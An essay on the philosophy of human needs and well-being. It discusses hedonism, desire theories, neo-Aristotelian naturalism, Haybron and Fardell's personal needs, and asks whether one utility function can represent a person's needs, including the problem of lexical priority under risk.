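A psychologically rich life is different from a happy or meaningful one. Young describes a study in which students who went abroad came to rate their lives as richer than students who stayed on campus did, without becoming happier or finding more meaning. Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, asked 158 students and then 435 American adults how often they had felt each of 100 emotions in the past month. People with happy lives stood out for happiness, satisfaction and a lack of regret, and people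 with meaningful lives for hope and passion. Those with psychologically rich lives reported more delight or thrill, but also more grief. If some people would accept more grief for a more interesting life, a planner who tried only to maximise everyone's pleasant feelings would serve them badly.

None of this makes psychological richness a need. In *Psychological Richness*, the psychologist Todd Kashdan discusses a draft critique that faults Oishi and his co-authors for moving from "some people value this" to "everyone would benefit from it". Kashdan imagines a monk who has lived contentedly in a stone room for decades, and a friend who quits good jobs to learn glassblowing. Her love of adventure is no evidence that adventure would be good for him. Kashdan also points out that when people described their ideal lives in their own words, they mentioned family, work, money, stability and peace,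 while psychological richness mostly came up after researchers put it on a checklist.

The objection is right about universal benefit, but it doesn't refute the evidence that people differ, and in a way depends on it. If the monk and the glassblower would each be miserable in the other's life, they differ in more than how strongly they want the same thing. They may have different needs, or they may share a need, such as a life they find worthwhile, and have different satisfiers for it.

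Even the majority's preference for happiness has limits. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (2024) presents data showing that many societies do not rank happiness among their top values, and that people in some societies do not want as much of it as possible. "WEIRD" is psychologists' term for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Oishi's participants had to choose one of three lives, and a person can choose the happy one without wanting to be as happy as possible.

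The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot (2014) studied smaller trade-offs. They compiled a long list of aspects of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists, and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that offered more of some aspects and less of others. From these choices they estimated how much people valued a small improvement in each aspect. People placed a high value on happiness and life satisfaction, but also on health, security, freedom, their family's well-being and living up to their values.

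These estimates are averages, so they show that people in general care about many things, but they are weaker evidence of how much priorities differ from person to person. An average weight for freedom could conceal one group that cares intensely about it and another that hardly cares. The method does have an advantage over asking people to rate how important things are, since people can rate everything as very important without giving anything up. It also suits differences in how strongly people care about things, since a common formula can give each person their own weights.

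People also use rating scales differently. In 2023 Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and other co-authors found substantial differences in scale use when they asked more than 3,000 online respondents questions that should have had the same answer for everyone. If one person's 9 is another's 7, some of the apparent variation in higher needs comes only from how people use the scale.

### What ordinary people count as a basic need

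The philosopher Thomas Pölzler and his co-authors have studied how English speakers in Britain and the United States use the phrase "basic need". Most philosophers who use the phrase mean things that everyone must have to avoid serious harm, whatever they or their culture believe. Participants in these studies disagreed with nearly every part of that definition.

In one study, 149 people read short descriptions of someone who lacked an unspecified thing, X, and judged whether X could still be a basic need. On average, participants were neutral about whether X could be a basic need if going without it did the person no serious harm. They slightly favoured the view that a basic need must help a person flourish, and firmly rejected the idea that it must be common to all cultures, or even to everyone within one culture.

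Because it is hard to reason about an unnamed X, the researchers then gave 314 new participants pairs of opposing statements. About half saw statements about what basic needs could or must be like. In this group, 73 per cent agreed that basic needs must always help us survive, and 54 per cent agreed that they must help us grow as people or live well. Only 12 per cent thought that basic needs could not differ between cultures, and 17 per cent thought that they did not depend on what the person believed. Yet 90 per cent accepted that people can be mistaken about their own basic needs, which is hard to reconcile with needs depending on belief.

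People's examples of basic needs were more conventional than their principles. When Pölzler and a colleague asked 95 people which basic needs came to mind, all of them mentioned food, 84 mentioned water and 69 mentioned shelter. Companionship came up 22 times, love 20 and education 14. People with higher incomes tended to have a narrower idea of basic needs, perhaps, the researchers suggest, because they expect to be the ones paying for them.

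The clearest departure from the philosophers is over universality, but I would not read too much into the 12 per cent.

Participants were choosing between "could differ" and "could not differ", and people readily agree that something could differ. Some may also have been thinking of satisfiers rather than needs. The researchers doubt this because most participants said afterwards that they had pictured needs such as food or water, but someone who pictures food may still be thinking of how much diets vary. How people use a phrase doesn't show whether their needs differ. But because they use it this way, a government that promises to meet "basic needs" may lead voters to expect more than a philosopher would.

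### Soper's dilemma

The philosopher Kate Soper, reviewing Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need*, described a dilemma for anyone who lists universal needs. Few people would deny that everyone needs whatever is essential to life and to "the good", but an official can't work out from this what to provide. A more detailed list may describe a good life only as one society sees it. Soper imagined Aristotle writing such a list. He might have included good meat, wine, leisure and democratic institutions for male citizens, and something else for women and slaves, mistaking the customs of his own city for human nature.

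Doyal and Gough responded to this problem by arguing that only satisfiers vary between cultures, and that statistics can show how well each country meets the intermediate needs. They set two standards. At the lower one, people have enough health and autonomy to choose how to take part in their own culture. At the higher one, they can also question that culture, try to change it through politics, or leave it for another. Their long-term benchmark was the level already achieved by Sweden, which had the best average performance.

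Soper saw difficulties in the details of this project but preferred it to relativism. She warned that people who care nothing about poverty elsewhere can easily pass off their indifference as respect for other cultures.

The reply works best for needs like nutrition, where researchers can count calories. Ana's songs and Luis's furniture share no such measurable property. Researchers can ask both how competent they feel, but an official couldn't tell from the answers whether to pay for a piano or a workshop. The higher standard is also open to Soper's objection, since a devout community that prizes obedience could regard the freedom to question one's culture as a liberal ideal. Doyal and Gough could answer that, without that freedom, members who would rather live differently have no way to discover that or say so.

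## Does a good human life require that non-basic needs be met?

Colin is a night watchman in his fifties. He is healthy, owns his flat and sleeps well. In his free time he walks along the canal and watches snooker. He has no curiosity about history, music or how things work. He sees his brother at Christmas, and otherwise his only social contact is nodding to the neighbours. He is content, and he isn't hiding loneliness or resigning himself to a disappointment. Is anything missing from his life?

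A psychologist familiar with Carvallo and Gabriel's work on people who keep others at a distance might advise a real Colin to find a friend, and few philosophers would object. But philosophers disagree about whether he would still be missing something if friends and books would make him no happier.

The phrase "a good human life" can mean a life that is good for the person who lives it, which philosophers call well-being, or the life of a good human being. A farm boy from the Sudetenland, whose case interested the British philosopher Philippa Foot, seems to have had the second kind of life but not the first. The Nazis condemned him to death because he would not serve in the SS. He wrote to his family that he would rather die than stain his conscience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) recounts. He acted as a good human being would, and lost most of his life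 as a result. Conversely, Colin might fall short as a human being without his life being any worse for him.

### Pleasure, and Mill's judges

The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) explains that hedonists take well-being to be the balance of pleasure over pain, both understood broadly. On this view, friendship, learning and art are good for people only to the extent that they enjoy them. If Colin gets as much pleasure from the canal as Ana gets from her songs, his life is as good for him as hers is for her. A higher need could be universal only if everyone happened to need the same thing to enjoy life.

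The philosopher Roger Crisp invented a case that makes this hard to accept. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which feels only a mild, steady pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If pleasures add up, a long enough oyster life contains more pleasure than Haydn's seventy-seven years, yet hardly anyone would choose the oyster's life.

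Robert Nozick raised a better-known objection by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are. Hedonists can reply that people dislike giving up the life they know. When Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, roughly half said they would stay. This weakens Nozick's objection but doesn't answer the one about the oyster.

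John Stuart Mill was a hedonist who thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed comparing two pleasures by the preferences of people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is of higher quality. Mill was confident that these judges would choose the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings. He also thought it easy to confuse happiness with contentment, which people with modest capacities need little to achieve. Colin prefers snooker to philosophy but has never tried philosophy, so Mill's test would exclude his preference.

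Many readers have found this elitist. Mill's partial answer was that the capacity for higher pleasures is widespread but easily lost, and that most young people lose it through dull work and poor company, so on this account Colin was unlucky rather than inferior.

The choice of judges is a more serious problem. People who know philosophy well are mostly people who enjoyed it enough to carry on. Cacioppo and Petty's university lecturers would be experienced judges of intellectual pleasure, but they could tell us only what is better for people like them. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people differ so much in what pleases them that they need different ways of living. His test therefore gives Colin a good reason to distrust his indifference to things he has never tried. But if Colin spent a year on them and was bored throughout, Mill could say only that he had lost the capacity to enjoy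 them, and it is hard to see what evidence could then count against the higher pleasures.

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) thought that Bentham and Mill went wrong at the start because they didn't notice how difficult the concept of pleasure is. Philosophers since Locke had treated pleasure as an inner impression. She thought that if pleasure was an inner impression, it was superficial to make it the point of everything people do. Hedonists can define pleasure more loosely, as any experience that someone likes having. But then the amount of pleasure in a life depends on what the person likes, and their theory is much closer to one based on desire.

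### What people want, and what they ought to want

Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well for them when they get what they want, whether or not they feel satisfied. On this view, if Ana wants to write songs and Colin doesn't, only Ana loses anything by not writing them. The theory explains why someone would refuse Nozick's machine. It also puts no limit on how much higher needs can differ from person to person.

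Satisfying some desires clearly doesn't make a life better. Derek Parfit imagined a cheap drug that gives no pleasure but causes agony when it wears off. An addict with a steady supply would satisfy a strong desire every day and gain nothing. One remedy is to count only "global" desires, which are about a person's life as a whole, since the addict presumably doesn't want an addicted life. Colin does well by this standard, because he has the life he wants. But Michael Plant, whose argument the Happier Lives Institute summarises, points out that people could then perfect their lives by wanting only trivially easy things, such as to have hair.

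Colin, who did not lower his demands on purpose, may never have encountered anything that would have raised them. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, observe that a person under a harsh regime may lack the courage to want freedom, and that inexperience or social conditioning can have the same effect. Many desire theorists therefore look to what people would want if they were fully informed. For Colin, that probably means what he would want after making friends and learning something about the world. But those experiences might change him, and it isn't obvious why what he would want then should decide what is good for him now.

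Critics also say that people want friendship because it is good, and that desire theorists have this explanation backwards. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a version of this argument in "The diversity of goods", an essay in Sen and Williams's volume. He argued that people regard some goals as higher than others, and that this is different from wanting them more. His examples include living by one's own convictions, the Christian love that Mother Teresa practised, liberation from domination, and the clear-headed rationality that utilitarians themselves admire.

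Nobody thinks that someone with no wish to be rich ought to pursue money. But people who value integrity will think someone coarse or cowardly if he cares nothing for it, and his saying so won't excuse him. They admire those who live up to a higher goal, sometimes despise those who don't, and feel something like awe towards the goal. Taylor found the same pattern outside morality. He would call a listener insensitive for rating Mozart no higher than Mozart's humdrum contemporaries, though he saw nothing wrong in not caring for Bruckner.

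If understanding the world is a higher good in this sense, Colin's lack of interest in it is a failing. But Taylor's evidence is mostly about what people admire, which bears on whether Colin is good as a human being rather than on whether his life is good for him. For example, we admire artists who wreck their health for their work, without thinking that it did them good.

Admiration and contempt are unreliable guides to what a good life requires. Aristocrats despised trade for centuries. Taylor noticed that people admire others merely for being beautiful, and admitted to an amused admiration for anyone who wins a contest by eating 22 pancakes. He also accepted that higher goals conflict, so no one can pursue them all. This makes it hard to treat his examples as needs that everybody has.

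Taylor replied to sceptics that a subject can be hard to argue about and still have right and wrong answers. He said philosophers who ignore higher goods because nobody can prove them are like a drunk who drops his key in a dark corner but looks for it under the street lamp because the light is better there. His reply is a good reason to keep looking for higher goods, but it gives Colin no way to tell a real one from the snobbery of his time.

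### What a human being needs in order to flourish

Neo-Aristotelian naturalists try to answer him by starting from the kind of creature he is. Anscombe pointed out that machinery needs oil because it runs badly without it, and that an organism likewise needs whatever it can't flourish without. Like McLeod, she thought such needs don't depend on what anyone wants. She found the step from facts about a plant to what the plant needs "not at all fishy".

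Anscombe suggested that the human species might "have" certain virtues in the same way that it has 32 teeth. Thirty-two is the number for the species, even though the average person has fewer. In a 1969 essay on promising, she took from Aristotle the idea that a thing can be necessary because some good cannot come about without it. Neo-Aristotelians call this an Aristotelian necessity. For example, people need the practice of making and keeping promises because they often have to rely on one another and can't always secure cooperation through force or affection.

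She did not claim to have completed the argument, which needed an account of human nature, human action, virtue and, above all, flourishing. In 1958 she saw "a huge gap" where these should be. She found it hard to believe that a man who is in pain, hungry, poor and friendless could be flourishing, however virtuous he was. She did not say whether someone like Colin, who is friendless but has none of the other troubles, could be.

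In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot tried to fill part of the gap. She drew on her student Michael Thompson, who argued that we can't recognise something as a living thing without some idea of how its kind lives. Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, gives the example "the Asian elephant has four legs", which would still be true if every living elephant had lost a leg to disease. It describes how elephants live, so an elephant with three legs is defective in that respect. A feature matters only if it plays a part in the animal's life. Foot told Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, that a peacock needs its colourful tail to get a mate, whereas a blue tit without its little patch of blue would only be odd.

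Foot applied the same reasoning to people. An animal that liked alcohol and had a large enough supply would probably drink itself to death, but people can understand what drink does to them and hold back. They therefore need temperance, much as a deer needs speed. They also need courage, because everyone faces danger and loss. Foot accepted that some needs vary with a society's way of life, but thought that a great many do not.

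The universal needs Philippa Foot describes go well beyond survival. In *Natural Goodness* she wrote that people need enough imagination to follow stories, join in songs and dances, and laugh at jokes, and that people without it are deprived even if they survive and have children. Her list is much less elitist than Mill's. Similarly, she thought that wisdom requires no unusual intelligence, only enough concern to learn what is worth having, and that someone who sacrifices good relationships for wealth or fame has failed to learn it.

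She did not think much of contentment. She recalled a doctor's description of a patient who had probably had a lobotomy and was perfectly happy picking up leaves all day. No loving father would arrange such an operation for a healthy child, so that kind of happiness can't be all we want for people we love.

Unlike the patient, Colin can follow a film and laugh at a joke. He has the capacities on Foot's list but makes little use of them. Foot thought that reason makes a large difference here. She considered being unable to have children a defect in a human being, but she denied that choosing childlessness or celibacy is a defective choice. "Human good is not the same as plant or animal good," she wrote. If people may decline something as central to animal life as reproduction, Colin may presumably decline company too, provided he has no bad reason for it. But Foot also told Voorhoeve that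 a life devoted to being fashionable would be superficial, and she took seriously the person who says on their deathbed that they wasted their life on things that didn't matter. We would need to know what makes a life deep to judge Colin's, and Foot admitted that she had not worked that out.

Rosalind Hursthouse gave the standard more structure in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). Among social animals, she argued, we judge an individual by how well its parts, behaviour and emotions serve four ends:

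- its own survival
- the continuance of the species
- its characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain
- the good functioning of its social group

Human beings have the same four ends, but unlike wolves, they have no single way of achieving them. According to Hursthouse, people characteristically live in ways that they can rightly see they have reason to adopt. They can therefore reject what nature seems to recommend. A character trait is a virtue if it serves the four ends in a way that reason can endorse.

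Hursthouse's ends do not include knowledge or art, so she gives Colin no direct reason to take up reading. He survives, enjoys himself, and does useful work for other people. Hursthouse would want to know whether he is honest and kind. Avoiding people because he despises them would be a vice, but if he is merely quiet, he may be a perfectly good human being.

The philosopher John Hare doubts that any of this follows from nature. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2*, he objects that plants of one species compete with each other and that as many are weak as strong, so we can't infer what it is for a plant to do well from what is typical of it. Hursthouse and Foot reply that their claims about a species were never statistical and already involve judgements of value. That answers the objection as Hare states it. But if the judgements of value come first,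 facts about the species can't settle disagreements about those judgements.

### Being a good specimen and being well off

Even if Foot is right and Colin is in some way a defective human being, that may not make his life worse for him. Foot thought there is something wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt, and with a bee that finds nectar but doesn't dance to show the others where it is. Levy (2009) uses these cases to argue that a natural defect need not harm the creature that has it. The wolf, for example, eats without risking injury in the hunt. Foot also described the reverse case, in which the swiftest deer runs ahead of the herd and into a hunter's trap.

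Lott defends a closer connection. He distinguishes having a capacity in good order from using it. The trap is bad for the deer because it stops the deer from running, feeding and doing other things deer do. Swiftness is still good for the deer, and the harm came from bad luck. Lott argues that a living thing benefits from whatever helps it live the life characteristic of its kind. Even a wolf in a zoo benefits from the keeper's meat only because the meat suits a wolf's digestion, and the wolf is worse off because it has no chance to hunt.

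Lott's human example is a woman whom an evil regime locks up alone for years because she refuses to cooperate. She has no books and cannot write or go outside. Her character may be admirable, but he concludes that her well-being suffers because she cannot listen, talk or share her life with anyone.

She is certainly badly off, but a hedonist or a desire theorist would agree, because she misses her family and wants to get out. So the example can't show that Lott's explanation is the right one. To show that, he would need someone who lives in the same way and likes it. Colin comes close, and it is much less clear that he has been harmed.

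Foot tried another way to connect goodness and benefit. She asked whether someone who had helped Frederick and Rosemary West, a couple who abused and murdered children, to continue with their horrible pleasures would have benefited them. She thought surely not, and inferred that our idea of a person's good excludes evil. Perhaps it does, although people may also refuse the word "benefit" because it sounds like approval. Even if Foot is right, her argument shows only that wicked pleasures do a person no good, so it doesn't apply to pleasures that aren't wicked, such as snooker.

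Neo-Aristotelians can give up the idea that biology will settle the matter. John Hacker-Wright complains that many readers ignore Foot's claim that the human good is of its own kind, and treat her as if she had based ethics on an empirical study of human nature. On his reading, Foot avoids the objection that what is typical may not be good, but no amount of observation could show that Colin needs friends. Schwartz (2017) argues that Foot's approach requires a fairly complete account of human nature, which human beings are in no position to construct. Some of Foot's claims, such as that people need courage, seem safe without such an account, but a claim that everyone needs intellectual interests would not.

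### Kraut on using one's powers

The American philosopher Richard Kraut starts by asking what is good for someone, so he does not have to argue from what makes a good specimen to what makes for well-being. In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), he argues that people flourish by developing their cognitive, affective, sensory, social and physical powers and enjoying the use of them. Everyone needs to do this, but in different ways. Luis uses his hands, eyes and judgement when he restores a chair, and Ana uses her ear and her feelings when she writes a song.

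Colin uses some of his powers too. Walking exercises his body and senses, and following a snooker match takes some thought. Kraut would say Colin flourishes less than he could, mainly because he makes so little use of his social powers.

Kraut's argument begins with children. Loving parents teach a child to talk, think, manage anger and get on with others. They do this for the child's sake, long before the child has any opinion on the matter. Most adults would consider losing their sight, memory or capacity for affection a misfortune in itself.

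Someone might object that parents develop a child's powers because they don't know what the child will grow up to enjoy, whereas Colin is an adult and knows what he enjoys. And if he lost his sight he would lose the canal, but he loses nothing he cares about by not reading. Kraut could answer that giving children powers would be pointless unless using them were good. But he also holds that using a power does people good only if they enjoy it. So by his own standard, a reading group that bored Colin would do nothing for him. Colin is missing something only if he could come to enjoy books or company, and that depends on what he in particular is like.

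### Haybron on individual nature

In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), Daniel Haybron argues that well-being consists in fulfilling oneself, so its standard is the individual's own nature. A large part of the self, in his view, is a person's emotional makeup, meaning what tends to leave that person at ease, absorbed and in good spirits. He takes happiness to be this broad emotional condition, not a sum of pleasant moments. Happiness must also be authentic to contribute fully to well-being, so contentment that rests on ignorance or manipulation contributes less to it.

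On this view, no higher need has to be universal. Most people have similar emotional makeups, so most will need company and something absorbing to do, but a person with an unusual temperament may need more or less of either. Ana may need to write songs because of her emotional makeup. Her commitments might also give her needs, but that is a separate argument.

Haybron argues against the view that people are better off the more fully they live up to a standard of human excellence. In his example, a diplomat called Angela could retire early to an easy, pleasant life with people she loves, or take a demanding new assignment that would use more of her abilities. The assignment might well be the more admirable choice, but Haybron sees no reason to think it must be better for Angela, and he seems right.

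Haybron's approach also has an advantage in judging the lives of people whose capacities differ greatly from the average. A woman with a severe intellectual disability may be happy with her family and her music. If the standard is what is normal for the species, her life must lack something important, even though she could never have had it. Haybron can say that her life may be going very well, because his standard is her own nature.

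The same feature raises the strongest objection, that damage can alter a person's nature. If the man picking up leaves now has a nature that this activity satisfies, he would seem to be fulfilled, and Foot's loving father would have no reason to refuse the operation. Haybron can reply that the operation destroyed much of the self that the man could have fulfilled, so the loss lies in the operation, not in what he does afterwards. This reply works for a sudden injury but is harder to apply to a change that takes thirty years.

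Colin might always have been solitary and liked routine. If so, his life suits him, and it would be hard to say what he is missing. Or he might once have been curious and sociable, and lost the habit over decades of night shifts. Haybron could then say that Colin has lost something important, even though he no longer minds. Colin would give an interviewer the same answer about how satisfied he was in either case. To find out which history was true, one would have to know what he was like at twenty, or see what happened if he moved to the day shift and somebody invited him to play snooker.

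## Can one utility function represent one person's needs?

Ana's employer offers her a promotion that would leave her no time to write songs. When she hesitates, he adds a higher salary, a car, and the use of a flat by the sea. If a utility function gives each perk a fixed number of points, some package of perks must be worth more to her than writing songs, but Ana thinks no package is. If she is right, writing songs is non-substitutable for her, meaning that no amount of other goods makes up for losing it.

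Marlowe Fardell's *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction* (2022) gives the fullest defence of people like Ana. Fardell argues that many lives contain such goods, and that no single scale can measure how well those lives are going. The theory concerns the structure of well-being, not its contents, so a desire theorist or an Aristotelian could accept it.

### Needs that come from commitments

According to Fardell, a categorical need has three marks:

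- It is final. The person must meet it for its own sake, and not just as a means to something else.
- It is real. There is a fact about whether the person has it, whatever they currently believe.
- It is inescapable. The person cannot get rid of it just by deciding to.

A need can have all three marks even if few people share it and nobody else has a duty to meet it. Most philosophers of need add that needs must be universal and minimal, because they want to use needs to work out what people owe one another. Fardell asks instead how a particular person should live, given what matters to them. For that purpose there can be personal needs, which are inescapable requirements that follow from one person's commitments. For example, Ana may need to write songs even if her neighbours have no duty to give her a piano.

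Fardell uses "commitment" to mean something a person cannot drop at will, such as a vocation, a close relationship, a cause or a religious tradition. Suppose two people spend every weekend gardening. One would take up sailing if she enjoyed it more, so gardening is her hobby. The other cannot give up gardening and finds that no other activity serves him as well, so he needs to garden. Fardell does not claim that everyone has commitments. Colin, the contented night watchman, may have none, in which case a single utility function might represent him very well.

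Many philosophers would object that people choose their ends and so cannot be bound by them. A painter needs brushes in order to paint, but she may not need to be a painter. Frankfurt wrote that when someone needs a thing only for an end he happens to desire, "his need for it is his own concoction". Fardell thinks this objection defeats some earlier theories. Joseph Raz took personal needs to be whatever someone requires to continue the life they have set out on, and David Miller at first derived needs from a person's plan of life. But people change their plans, and Miller later abandoned his view partly for that reason.

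Fardell answers that people do not choose all their ends. The evidence is what the British philosopher Bernard Williams called practical necessity, the sense that one must, or cannot, do something. Frankfurt found a similar experience in Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Williams thought that people also feel practical necessity outside morality. The feeling can be mild. Ana, for example, might sit down one evening and feel that she has to get on with the second verse.

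Practical necessity is different from compulsion. Most people could hardly bring themselves to put a hand into a meat grinder, whatever was at stake, but that is only an aversion. Someone who experiences practical necessity accepts that the demand has authority, and may still ignore it out of tiredness or weakness. This distinction helps separate the composer from the addict, whom Frankfurt's definition of a constrained need seemed to group together. Both feel driven, but the addict may deny that his craving gives him any reason to act, whereas the composer thinks she ought to write.

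It helps less with a willing addict or a member of a cult. Fardell grants that the experience can mislead, and that people can have commitments they have not yet discovered. A man may be certain at 25 that he has to be an actor, yet be a happy accountant at 40. He may have lost a commitment or never had one, and Fardell offers no reliable way to tell which. Still, it would be hard to deny that commitments exist, since few parents could decide to stop caring what happens to their children.

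### What can replace what

Fardell makes two claims about how personal needs fit into a person's well-being. The first is that no number of non-needs can take priority over a need. A non-need is worth having for its own sake, but the person does not have to have it. Mill held a similar view about higher pleasures, but Fardell gives a new reason for it. If Ana's songs were merely worth far more than a car, enough cars would match them, so Fardell denies that the difference is one of amount. A car would make Ana's life more attractive, but her commitment places a demand on her that she does not meet by adding attractive things to her life.

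This can sound puritanical, because Fardell thinks that for many people pure pleasure is a non-need. But people also take pleasure in meeting their needs, and someone can be genuinely committed to science-fiction B-movies. Fardell is also open to the philosopher Richard Arneson's suggestion that a good life requires some "cheap thrills". If Arneson is right, someone who can honour a commitment only through years of dull work faces a conflict between two needs. Fardell thinks that abandoning the commitment would not be the better choice if the dullness is bearable.

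The second claim is that meeting one need does not make up for leaving another unmet. Suppose Ana is as committed to her ill mother as to songwriting. If she gives up songwriting to nurse her mother, she may be doing the right thing, but her mother's comfort does not make up for the lost songs. Each commitment matters for its own sake, so Fardell denies that needs supply different amounts of a common quantity, "neededness". Better measurement would not help, because there is no such quantity to measure. One consolation is that failure in one part of a life cannot cancel out success in another.

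A person's life can still be good when some of their needs go unmet. Fardell allows that one can count the commitments a person is meeting and that, other things equal, more is better. But for Fardell the total has no importance of its own, so someone who acquires a new commitment and meets it is no better off in this respect than before. That is hard to accept, because a man who becomes a devoted father at 45 seems to have gained something more than new demands that he meets. Fardell could say that the man had needed a family all along, but that won't be true of every such father.

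Some shortfalls also seem to matter more than others. Ana would miss an evening's writing to take her mother to hospital, but not to take her to the hairdresser. A critic could say that she must be weighing amounts of something after all.

### The argument for a single scale

Fardell calls this critic a structural monist, someone who thinks that well-being comes in amounts of one thing, or that we can at least represent it that way. A structural monist can still accept that there are several kinds of good. James Griffin listed several, and remarked that our central pursuits can seem to choose us. But he also argued that people make rational trade-offs between different goods, and inferred that there must be a single scale of well-being, though often an incomplete one.

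Fardell replies that people can rank outcomes without consulting a scale. They can think a decision through and only then give the better option a higher number. In David Wiggins's words, the ranking may "sum up deliberation effected by quite other means". Ana's decisions about the hospital and the hairdresser show that she can rank outcomes, but not that she added anything up to do so.

John Broome's argument is harder to answer because it does not assume any amounts at the start. *Weighing Goods* (1991) begins with a ranking of outcomes by how good they are for a person. If that ranking satisfies the axioms of utility theory, one can prove that numbers exist that fit it (the chapter *The Separability Theorems* covers the mathematics). The goodness of an outcome then behaves like a sum of amounts, one from each consideration in its favour. The monist gets a scale without having to claim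 that songs and mothers provide the same thing.

The most important axiom here is independence, also called separability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces it with the example of someone choosing between a small, central flat for £800 a month and a larger one in the suburbs for £600. They could give each flat points for location, size and rent and add them up. This works only if the importance of one feature relative to another stays the same whatever else is true.

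Let x be a central location and y an extra room, and let c_x and c_y be how much each adds to the case for choosing a flat. Independence requires that no third consideration, z, changes the ratio c_x/c_y. If location counts for twice as much as an extra room, it must still do so after the tenant buys a car. Many tenants would disagree, because a car makes the suburbs more convenient. Independence does allow the ratio to change with the amounts of x and y, since a second extra room may matter less than the first.

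Fardell disputes the assumption that independence holds for personal needs, not the proof itself. If Ana valued three years of songwriting as much as two years of caring for her mother, whatever else happened in her life, enough of one would always make up for losing the other. Neither would then be a need in Fardell's sense, so independence must fail if personal needs exist. A monist can instead keep independence and conclude that personal needs don't exist. Fardell therefore has to show how anyone could choose rationally without fixed rates of exchange.

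### The doctor and the scientist

Fardell cites the philosopher Henry Richardson, who argued that people often resolve conflicts by specifying their ends, which means working out what their general aims amount to in practice. Someone who wants dinner and finds a restaurant closed can go elsewhere, since that restaurant was only one way of getting dinner.

In Fardell's example, a young person feels compelled to become both a doctor and a scientist, and neither career would make up for missing the other. A monist would estimate how much well-being each would bring and recommend the higher total. On Richardson's approach, she first asks what she is committed to. She may find that she is committed to humanitarian aid and scientific inquiry rather than to the two careers themselves, in which case she could become an immunologist. This would change the form each commitment takes without trading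 one for the other.

Adding a third commitment makes it easier to see how independence fails. Suppose she also has to live near her ailing father, in a town with a hospital but no laboratory. She might pursue her research there by studying how her own patients respond to treatment. Her commitment to her father then makes a university laboratory matter less to her, relative to a hospital post, than it did before he fell ill.

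A monist could instead say that the laboratory is worth as much to her as ever, but the hospital now scores higher because it is near her father. A monist would also recommend immunology, since it scores well for both medicine and research. The two views differ when no job combines her commitments. Fardell accepts that this often happens, and that the woman then suffers a loss that nothing makes up for. A monist has to say that the career she chose, if it is good enough, fully makes up for the one she gave up. Fardell's description is closer to how many people feel about such choices, but Fardell says little about how the woman should choose in that situation, when a scale would be most useful.

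Monists can also save independence by redescribing the outcomes, giving one value to laboratory work while her father is well and another to laboratory work while he is ill. No third consideration can change the ratio between two goods once their descriptions include all the circumstances. Fardell agrees that this is always possible, but objects that it makes independence trivial. No choice she made could count against it, and the numbers would only repeat her ranking of the outcomes, so nobody could use them to work out what she should do next.

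The charge is fair if options can be redescribed without limit, but some new descriptions are sensible. "A central location for someone without a car" is a natural thing to value, and the description applies to thousands of flats. A reasonable test is whether a new description helps predict choices other than the ones that prompted it.

However, even a trivial utility function is a utility function. Fardell accepts that people can rank whole outcomes, and doubts that the ranking of two outcomes should depend on what else is available. If Ana could rank every life open to her without contradicting herself, some set of numbers would fit her ranking, but it would not include a weight for each of her needs. Someone would need those weights to write a formula for helping her in new situations, though not to record her choices.

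### Eleven holidays and a tiny risk

Suppose someone writes such a formula anyway, say U = 10N + P, where N is the number of years Ana spends writing songs, which is a need for her, and P is the number of holidays she takes by the sea, which are a pastime. A year of songwriting adds 10 to U and eleven holidays add 11, so U is higher if she gives up the year for the holidays. Raising the weight on N from 10 to 1,000 only means that it takes 1,001 holidays to outweigh the year.

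Under lexical priority, we compare two outcomes by N alone, and look at P only if N is the same in both. No number of holidays can then outweigh even a day of songs. This rule captures Fardell's first claim as long as Ana knows exactly what will happen.

She rarely does, since any holiday carries some small risk of an accident that would end her songwriting. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner extended lexical priority to risky choices, and Fishburn (1971) later gave a simpler derivation. Each option gets a list of expected values, which are averages weighted by how likely each result is. We compare the first numbers on the lists, and move to the next only if they are equal. If Ana stays at home, she has one year of songs and no holidays, or (1, 0). Ten holidays with a one-in-a-billion risk to the year of songs come to (0.999999999, 10). The first number is lower, so she must stay at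 home, even if the trip offered a thousand holidays. In general, she has to give up any amount of pastime to cut a risk to N by one in a billion. On the original formula, that risk takes away only a hundred-millionth of a point.

Fardell takes this objection very seriously but leaves it for later work. A footnote outlines the reply that when people are right to risk their needs, they typically do so for the sake of other needs. That might justify Ana's drive to see her mother, but it is less convincing for her drive to the beach. She may need some pleasure in her life, but she doesn't need this trip and could pick a safer pleasure.

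In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that defenders of lexical priority have three options, all bad. If they tolerate no risk to the higher good, it dictates almost every choice, because almost any action might endanger it. If they tolerate any risk short of certainty, the priority almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain. They could instead set a threshold, say 1 per cent. But suppose Ana considers two hobbies, each with a 0.9 per cent chance of ending her songwriting. The threshold permits either hobby alone but not both, because together they carry a risk of about 1.8 per cent. She could apply the threshold to her total risk over a lifetime, but the risks of everyday life would eventually add up to 1 per cent.

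Giving the higher good infinite value does not help either. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three medicines that each cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20 per cent with the first, 1 per cent with the second and one in a hundred million with the third. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, so the three medicines rank equally, although the doctor should obviously use the third. Hausner's lists rank the medicines correctly, but they do not solve the problem of tiny risks.

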